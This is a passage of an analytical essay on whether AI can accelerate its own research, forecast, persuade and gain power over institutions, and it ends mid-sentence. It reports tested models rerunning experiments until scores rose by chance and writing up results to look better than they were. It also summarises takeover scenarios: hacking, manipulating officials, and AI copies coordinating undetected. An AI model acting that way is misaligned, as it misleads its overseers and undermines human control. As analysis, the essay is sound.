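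Adoption figures hardly test the arguments from scattered knowledge and from people's responses, which mostly concern what a planner could achieve. The figures are also a poor test of Patel's argument that firms will quickly adopt AI once it can do an employee's job, because AI can't do that yet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Some of the slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to institutions may therefore come from the limits of AI itself. If a model does meet that standard and banks still take five years to give it an employee's work, Patel will have been wrong. Adoption within a few months would instead make Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades much harder to defend.

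## Whether AI can speed up research despite limits on computing and experiments

How long AI's own limits hold firms back depends on how fast AI improves, and AI now does part of the work of improving AI. If this work speeds up enough, the other limits could ease much sooner than their history suggests. Better models would need less checking, and machines would take over more than 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If slow steps hold up AI research too, the historical pace is a better guide.

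### How AI could speed up its own improvement

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. Researchers find better algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Developers can then train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model helps to find the next algorithms. But new ideas get harder to find, so research speeds up only if the help from models grows faster than the difficulty.

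Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and chips stays fixed. In their model this happens if:

r × g × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, or how many times the efficiency of algorithms doubles for each doubling of research effort. It is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The term c, about 6.5, is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, when efficiency rises 2.7-fold. The term g is the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. This gain has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

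Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, research effort roughly doubles as well, which is just enough to offset ideas having become harder to find. The table shows what happens above and below that 15% threshold, assuming that the first doubling takes eight months, close to the recent trend, and that doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery.

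| Gain in research effort per point | Research effort after efficiency doubles | Months for the first, second and third doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 times | 8, 11, 14 |
| 15% | 2 times | 8, 8, 8 |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 8, 6.5, 5 |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI's help with engineering was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. However, the gain per point may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold.

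A loop below the threshold still makes research faster than it would be without AI, but research can't keep accelerating unless companies keep adding chips and people. They are doing both, and the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

### Where the loop could break

People are one possible bottleneck. If AI can write and run experiments but can't judge which are worth running, research can go only as fast as people can choose them. Chips for experiments are another. Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of models, and the other 90% on experiments. Some researchers also argue that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data. Removing junk from web text improves that data only once, although AI could help to make new material for models to practise on.

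AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the system. If the software that runs on a chip already achieves half of the chip's maximum performance, AI can at most double that by improving the software, so progress would speed up for a while and then stall. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives examples of easier and harder gains. In the easier case, an AI method made one piece of chip software over 15% faster than the best human versions by executing much the same strategy better. In the harder case, people competing in a public contest to train a small language model quickly had earlier cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, with a new training method that came out of original mathematical research.

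Even runaway acceleration in AI research might not carry over to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that firms pay for. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI might become very good at improving them while remaining mediocre at running a hospital.

### More AI researchers and better ones

The simplest models of the loop treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of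 computing.

Progress in one cannot replace progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, a company gets a vast amount of whatever AI can already do, and the tasks left to people hold everything up, as in the weak-link formula. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of them. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both of these ratios to exceed 1:

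growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

Tadepalli puts the first at 1.07 and the second at 3.45. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs within the range of published estimates, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. In the model, efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, which suggests that a shortage of cheap AI labour is more likely to limit AI research than a shortage of tasks that AI can do.

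I would not put much weight on either ratio.

The capability figure rests on the assumption that the length of a task decides whether AI can do it, so that each doubling in the length AI can manage automates about 60% of the remaining work. But some short tasks need judgement that AI lacks. Published estimates of efficiency gains range from 9% a year to a tripling each year. The low figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who traced a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 and found that only 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefit does not depend on the scale of training. If that pattern continues, better algorithms will achieve much less when the supply of chips stops growing. However, researchers may have found algorithms that depend on scale mainly because they were planning for bigger models, and they might look for different ones if they were not.

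### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that experiments need. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies changed their mix of staff and computing as computing became cheaper relative to pay.

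Their first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, is 2.58. At that value, when the relative price of computing halves, companies use six times as much of it per researcher. If companies can substitute one for the other so easily, AI researchers could make up for scarce chips by designing experiments more carefully.

Their second estimate is about zero, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. It is based on the number of experiments close in size to the newest models, instead of raw computing. Suppose a company has six times as much computing per researcher as before, but its newest model also takes six times as much to train. Each researcher can still run only the same number of full-size experiments. The company seems to have replaced people with computing when raw computing is measured, but not when experiments are counted.

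If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved. In that case, human researchers could have set off the explosion on their own.

The data cannot show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. The exact ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but a change in it would distort both estimates, especially the second. It would be more useful to know how well small experiments predict results in large models. If AI gets better at making such predictions, a company will need fewer large experiments, and the second estimate will be too pessimistic.

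Experiments can also be hard to interpret. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) reports tests of seven methods by which AI agents improve their own prompts and skills, using over 10 million calls to language models. The agents proposed helpful changes, but the scores used to select changes were no better than chance at distinguishing helpful ones from harmful ones. This can happen because small improvements are hard to detect. A tester needs about 20,000 fresh problems for each version to detect a one-point improvement in an agent that solves half its problems. Generating more ideas does not reduce that number, but better-designed tests can.

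### What AI has contributed to AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and the company published only the totals. By Amdahl's law, if 26% of the work took no time at all, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

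METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests a larger effect. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this already meets Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration, which the company had said it "may imminently meet".

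This is the best direct evidence that the loop is working, but outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration would continue with a fixed supply of chips and staff.

AI has performed much less well in tests where it works alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recent human method the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Epoch AI put Fable 5's share at 2%, and Owen and Bye say its method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until their scores improved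 by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have judged rival answers to their own questions harshly. Still, Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* fairly points out that most other tests cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

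Newer models do better, but the pattern is similar. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports how 13 models did on 45 AI research tasks, scored by how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect result they closed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 29.7%, compared with 24.9% for a model released about a month earlier. A perfect result is not always possible, so 29.7% may be better than it sounds. No system averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, though the agents had at most 12 hours on a powerful chip per task, which is very little for pre-training research.

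They did better on post-training, which shapes a model after that first stage. OpenAI has already used AI for this outside of tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did the work from a fairly vague prompt.

Judgement remains a weakness of AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially at some tasks, but when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

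These results are consistent with a doubling of research speed at Anthropic, where people supply the judgement and agents do much of the rest. Research goes twice as fast if AI in effect removes half of the work. For it to go ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90% of the work, including much of the choosing and interpreting that AI still does poorly. Further acceleration therefore depends on whether AI acquires that judgement. Tests so far show rapid progress, but not that AI has acquired it.

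### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematics has neither of the main bottlenecks in AI research, because a proof needs no experiment and a computer can check it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the day after its release. Better reasoning was enough to solve the problem because there was no physical obstacle.

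A new drug has to go through trials in people. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated the average time from the start of each stage to the start of the next.

| Stage | What happens | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Researchers test safety and doses, usually in a few dozen people | 20 months |
| Phase 2 | They look for signs that the drug works, often in a few hundred patients | 30 months |
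| Phase 3 | They compare it with a placebo or existing treatment, often in thousands of patients | 31 months |
| Review | Regulators examine the results | 16 months |

The total is about eight years, and laboratory work before the trials adds several more. AI can shorten some of this. Suppose a trial spends 20 months recruiting patients, follows the last of them for 12 months, and needs 4 months for analysis. If AI halves the recruitment time and makes the analysis almost instantaneous, the trial takes 22 months instead of 36. The 12 months of follow-up remain, because testing whether a drug prevents strokes over a year requires following patients for a year. A blood test that reliably predicted strokes could replace some of the wait, but researchers would first need long trials to show that the test was reliable.

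Choosing better drugs to test could help more than running faster trials. Only about one in eight drugs that enter trials reaches the market. If AI doubled that share, testing the same number of drugs would produce twice as many treatments, though each would still take years.

Much of the delay also comes from frictions that people can remove in an emergency. In 2020, BioNTech and Pfizer's Covid vaccine went from the first trial injection to British authorisation in about seven months. The companies overlapped the trial phases, and results came quickly because so many people were catching the virus, which happens with few diseases.

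The economist Ben Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did all the research work that needs no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics and three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*. If Amdahl's law were the only limit, these figures would mean that physical work takes up about 7% of research in the first group and 25–33% in the second. The 15-fold figure may be too high for AI research, because its experiments need scarce chips even though they need no physical activity.

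The results of faster research would still have to spread to the rest of the economy. EconoTimes also reports that Alex Imas and co-authors distinguish two thresholds. Once AI is competent at individual tasks, wages and prices may change gradually while industries keep much the same structure. Once AI agents can coordinate well inside a firm, employment, wages and the dominance of large firms could change abruptly. The same distinction applies to a laboratory, where an agent that runs one experiment well is far less useful than a team of agents that can manage a whole research programme.

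### Chips as a bottleneck that governments can tighten

When AI does the research, chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments, so a shortage slows both. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these multiply useful computing about 11-fold a year. If a developer's stock of chips stopped growing, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, and progress that now takes a year would take about 2.2 years. It would take longer if new algorithms depend on larger scale, as Gundlach's results suggest.

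The US government has begun to use this bottleneck more forcefully. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia's advanced chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for such chips if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That report relies on unnamed sources, but the figure is close to what the growth rates imply.

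Chip controls can delay a country's most advanced AI research by years, but they are much less able to stop its firms from using what today's models can already do, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips each task needs. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a task that needs 1,000 chips today will need about 37 in three years.

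## Whether greater intelligence brings power over people and institutions

Governments can withhold chips from an AI developer because the law gives them that authority. The officials who refuse the licences don't have to be cleverer than the engineers who want the chips. It is less clear whether officials could resist an AI system far cleverer than any person. Power here means the ability to change one's surroundings, including what other people do. If intelligence reliably brings power, such a system could get around permits, licences and unwilling voters. If it doesn't, these obstacles would stop the system much as they stop very intelligent people.

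### Why the cleverest people are not in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses this debate. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay replaces it with capability, meaning what a system can do, and power. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare AI systems with people who use AI.

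Some writers accept that AI's capabilities may keep growing indefinitely, and want to stop capable systems from acquiring power, for example by giving each system access only to what its task requires. Writers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental work, doubt that anyone could keep doing this, and put more effort into making sure an AI has the right goals.

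Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, also separates intelligence from power. Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, until someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. Trump can give orders because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate. Developers mostly train AI to do valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel sees little connection between skill at those tasks and power.

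The fact that physicists don't run the world is weaker evidence against intelligence bringing power than it seems. Suppose intelligence and power are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, so intelligence helps but many other things matter too. The most powerful person in a million would be about 4.8 standard deviations above average in power, but on average only 1.4 above in intelligence (0.3 × 4.8). About 8% of people are more intelligent than that. Leaders' intelligence would therefore look unremarkable even if being more intelligent helped everyone gain power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that powerful people benefit from other people's intelligence by hiring them, physicists included.

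Patel also argues that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many such inventors helped Britain build an empire. Patel cites Garett Jones's finding that a country's average IQ predicts its success much better than a person's IQ predicts their income. That comparison is hard to interpret, because richer countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Trevithick is a better example, since Britain had the mines, banks and factories to use his invention.

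Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the whole world. AI would still gain power this way, and people might lose theirs.

### How a cleverer system might gain power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the best-known case that intelligence leads to power. Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most: planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology, making money and improving one's own intelligence. An AI good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that such a system could start without a body or an official position, because it could pay or trick someone on the internet to get the first physical steps carried out.

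In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view, a capable system can earn, buy or fake the authority and trust that Patel describes. For example, if a council refused permission for a hospital site that an AI had chosen, the AI could write a more persuasive application, earn enough money to buy another site, invent a design that fits a smaller plot, or break into the council's computers.

Copies of an AI can share what they learn, which would appeal to employers but could also help the AI gain power. A reader who replied to Patel's essay argued that thousands of nearly identical copies could cooperate towards their own goals in ways people would struggle to detect. This is a good answer to Patel because, if power comes from getting many minds to work together, copies of one AI have an advantage over strangers, who must first learn to trust one another. But even if the copies cooperate, banks, courts and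 armies do not have to obey them. The copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that exposes one may expose them all.

Unpredictability may limit manipulation too. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that parts of the human brain may be chaotic, in which case even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone would respond. Their readers objected that control often doesn't require such precise prediction. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's whole path, but can keep it within reach of the flippers. Similarly, although individual lives have proved hard to predict, a manipulator who needed only a few people to agree could still succeed by approaching thousands.

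### Forecasting contests

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think that much of the error at both tasks is due to chance, and that people already perform close to the best possible level.

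Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup that people and machines can both enter. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AFP reported the next month, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that AI systems had taken the top two places. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but concluded in August that it was now close. (de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

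The cup rewards forecasters for answering many questions as well as for answering them accurately. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in summer 2025. Only 51 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot came 37th among them too, so everyone ahead of it had also answered that many. Answering every question is easy for a machine but takes a person a lot of time.

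A fairer test compares people and machines on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how ten professional forecasters did against a team of the ten best bots. Scores depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. The last column of the table converts the professionals' lead into the extra probability they typically gave to the right answer on a yes-or-no question.

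| Round | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Extra probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 11.3 | 12% |
| October to December 2024 | 8.9 | 9% |
| January to March 2025 | 17.7 | 19% |
| April to June 2025 | 20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer result is a statistical tie, because a lead that small could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Having more bots did not help either. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points because the weaker bots lowered the team's score.

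The Forecasting Research Institute runs another test, ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cited the institute's projection that AI would match them by mid-2027. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems probably already had. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

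Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but only just. If people are close to the limit set by chance, the bots should stop improving at about the professionals' level. The prediction will have failed if the bots pull clearly ahead over the next few rounds.

Even then, better forecasts would not automatically bring power. An AI could get rich by betting on events only if it beat the market's odds. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after allowing for the chance that some entrants would do well by luck, none of the 527 reliably beat that price, and neither did the superforecasters.

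A planner also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges, for example how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They are hard to test because only one of the futures happens. Until researchers can test them, forecasting contests will mainly measure how well AI predicts events it isn't trying to influence.

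### How well AI persuades

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a version of GPT-4o, moved their ratings by 11.8 points relative to a control group. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

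*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with real campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The AI replied to what each person said and had more time to make its case, writing about 600 words, while the video lasted a minute at most.

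*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and includes the strongest human opposition. Its debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
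|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster than people but think this is irrelevant in most areas. Speed mattered a great deal in written persuasion, because it let the AI make many more factual claims.

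Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of it remained after a month. In the comparison with debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

### Changing minds and changing actions

Changing what someone thinks is different from getting them to do something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation with AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who disagreed with the cause, while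 signatures came mainly from those who already supported it.

The study with debaters found a similar result for donations. In its final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

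None of this tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because signing a petition one agrees with is not against one's interest, and people often give to charity without an AI to persuade them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events are already proving the prediction wrong, citing suicides that people have linked to long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are serious, but they cannot show whether an AI has more influence than a trained person would. Researchers can't ethically run an experiment to find out, so the prediction may never get a proper test.

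People's self-interest protects them less than it seems to. Someone who seeks power rarely needs people to act knowingly against their own interest. Employees do what they are told because they are paid, and the victim of a fraud believes the investment is a good one. An AI that can mislead people about their interests doesn't have to overcome their self-interest. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

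Reaching people is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that one conversation with AI permanently changes the vote of one person in fifty. Winning 300,000 votes would then take 15 million conversations. The typical conversation in the study with debaters lasted 14 minutes, so at that length they would take 3.5 million hours of voters' time. Running the AI would cost little, but most people would not spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a campaign's chatbot unless someone paid them, as the researchers did.

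That obstacle is smaller for a chatbot that people already use every day, because they come to it with their own questions. A rival campaign could also use AI, and the two might largely cancel out, as in Tullock's contests. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models would still have an advantage, because they could decide which positions their models will argue for. In that case, persuasive AI would increase its owners' power, whether or not the AI had any aims of its own.

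### Power that people hand over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that an AI might not have to persuade or outwit anyone to gain power, because people may give it power one task at a time. In the paper's account, economies, governments and culture serve people as well as they do because people vote, choose what to buy, and also do the work on which these institutions depend. Employers need staff and governments need taxpayers. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse.

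AI that does this work more cheaply would remove the dependence. A company might replace its analysts, and later the managers who read their reports. The government would eventually collect most of its tax from AI companies instead of wages, and automated security forces would not refuse orders. Each decision could make sense to the person making it, because a company that kept more expensive human staff would lose customers to one that did not.

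The changes would also reinforce one another. Companies with few employees could spend their profits lobbying for favourable laws, while people whose work nobody needed would have less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose influence over its future, even if no AI tried to take over.

Oil-rich states are the closest existing comparison, because a government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' taxes. Many of these states are autocracies, but the evidence on oil's political effects is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross has found that oil helps autocrats stay in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and remained one. If AI has similar effects, a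 country's existing institutions will matter a lot.

Critics can also point to pensioners, who do little paid work but have plenty of influence because they vote and own property. If people kept their votes and owned shares in the AI companies, they might not need jobs to keep their power. But votes and shares give people power only while courts and officials respect them. Pensioners' rights have the support of a society that still needs most other adults to work, and nobody knows how well those rights would last if it no longer did.

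AI could also help people notice the problem and resist it. If AI systems did what their users asked, every voter could have an adviser that read draft laws and helped organise opposition. Such advice would not remove competitive pressure, because even a company that fully understood the danger could go bankrupt if it acted alone. But people have overcome that kind of pressure before, for instance through laws against child labour, which meant that employers no longer had to compete with rivals who used it.

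Humanity as a whole would not necessarily lose power, either. The owners of the AI companies, or the officials who command automated armies, might gain a great deal. Most people would then lose influence to other people, a danger many societies have faced before. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the owners face competition too and may have to follow their AI systems' advice to stay in business.

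Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. But they also say that if a person has to approve every AI decision, either people will approve decisions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor will win. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the same mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor think audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs can keep people in control at a lower cost. This is plausible while people can still judge the work, but harder to rely on as AI becomes more capable than the people checking it.

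The argument that AI could gradually take power from people is therefore persuasive about the direction of the pressure, but much less persuasive about how much power people would lose or whether they could regain it. It also depends on AI being able to do most human work, which it can't yet do.

### What social friction can hold back

Social friction works best against an AI that tries to gain power without people's consent. Intelligence alone does not give a system the legal right to money, a building or control of an army. To get them, it has to get past identity checks, contracts and officials who may refuse. The persuasion experiments suggest that AI could persuade some of these officials, especially in writing, but that its influence fades and it has to get their attention first.

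Friction is a much weaker check on power that people hand over, because they remove the obstacles themselves. A hospital might spend two years testing an AI that writes up doctors' notes, two more on one that schedules operations, and another five on one that decides which patients to treat first. Committees review each system properly, and each is safer than the one it replaces. After nine years the hospital depends on AI for decisions that its staff used to make, and many of the people who knew how to make them have retired. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would give the hospital more time to notice what it was losing, but no particular reason to stop handing decisions to AI.

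## Whether frictions protect institutions, and what happens when AI removes them

Slow approval can stop a faulty AI system from reaching every ward of a hospital on the same day, though it may not stop the hospital from handing its decisions to AI. Slow approval also delays good systems for patients who need them. Research on resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep working, helps explain which delays and duplications are worth having.

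### Why efficient systems can be fragile

In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling pointed out that a system can be very steady and still be easy to destroy. One of his examples was the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that kills much of the mature fir in eastern Canada's forests every few decades. Foresters sprayed insecticide to protect the timber, and harvests held up. But the outbreaks had been clearing the old firs on which budworms thrive. Spraying let those firs survive over a larger area, so the foresters had to keep spraying to prevent a much bigger outbreak. The spraying kept the yield steady but made the forest less able to recover.

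The psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control), worked out how many responses a controller needs. Ashby's law of requisite variety, published in 1956, applies when any one response leads to a different result for each disturbance:

number of different results ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

A hospital with three emergency plans for twelve kinds of emergency will get at least four different results. To get the same good result every time, it needs twelve plans. Replacing those with a few standard plans saves money until an unusual emergency happens. Slack lets the hospital manage with fewer plans, because a spare tank of oxygen keeps patients breathing whether a pipe has burst or a delivery is late.

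The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small faults turn into disasters, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room's indicator showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Another instrument made it look as if there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents like this are bound to happen where parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and events move too fast for people to work out what is wrong. Slowing the process down gives them time. Adding safety equipment is less reliable, because every extra part can interact with the others. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant.

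The political scientist Elinor Ostrom defended another kind of apparent waste, the duplication among America's many small police departments, which reformers in the 1970s wanted to merge. Ostrom and colleagues found that small departments were at least as good as large ones at patrolling, but that crime laboratories worked better on a large scale. She favoured polycentric government, in which many decision-making bodies overlap and act partly on their own. A bad rule then does only local harm, neighbours can copy a better one, and a larger authority can step in if a small one fails.

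This protection depends on the centres making different mistakes. Suppose each of ten councils has a 10% chance of adopting a disastrous rule. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten adopt it is one in ten billion. If all ten follow the advice of the same AI model, that chance could be as high as 10%.

### What slack and delay are worth

The value of slack is easiest to see in a queue. Suppose one official reviews applications that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait before a review starts is:

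average wait = average time per review × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the official's time that reviews take up. The table assumes that a review takes one day on average.

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day |
| 80% | 4 days |
| 90% | 9 days |
| 95% | 19 days |
| 99% | 99 days |

A manager who raises the official's workload from 80% to 95% of capacity gets 19% more work done but makes applicants wait almost five times as long. At 100% or above, the queue keeps growing until demand falls or someone hires help. An office may therefore need spare capacity that looks wasteful in an ordinary week to cope with a bad one.

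Delay can be worth its cost too, if:

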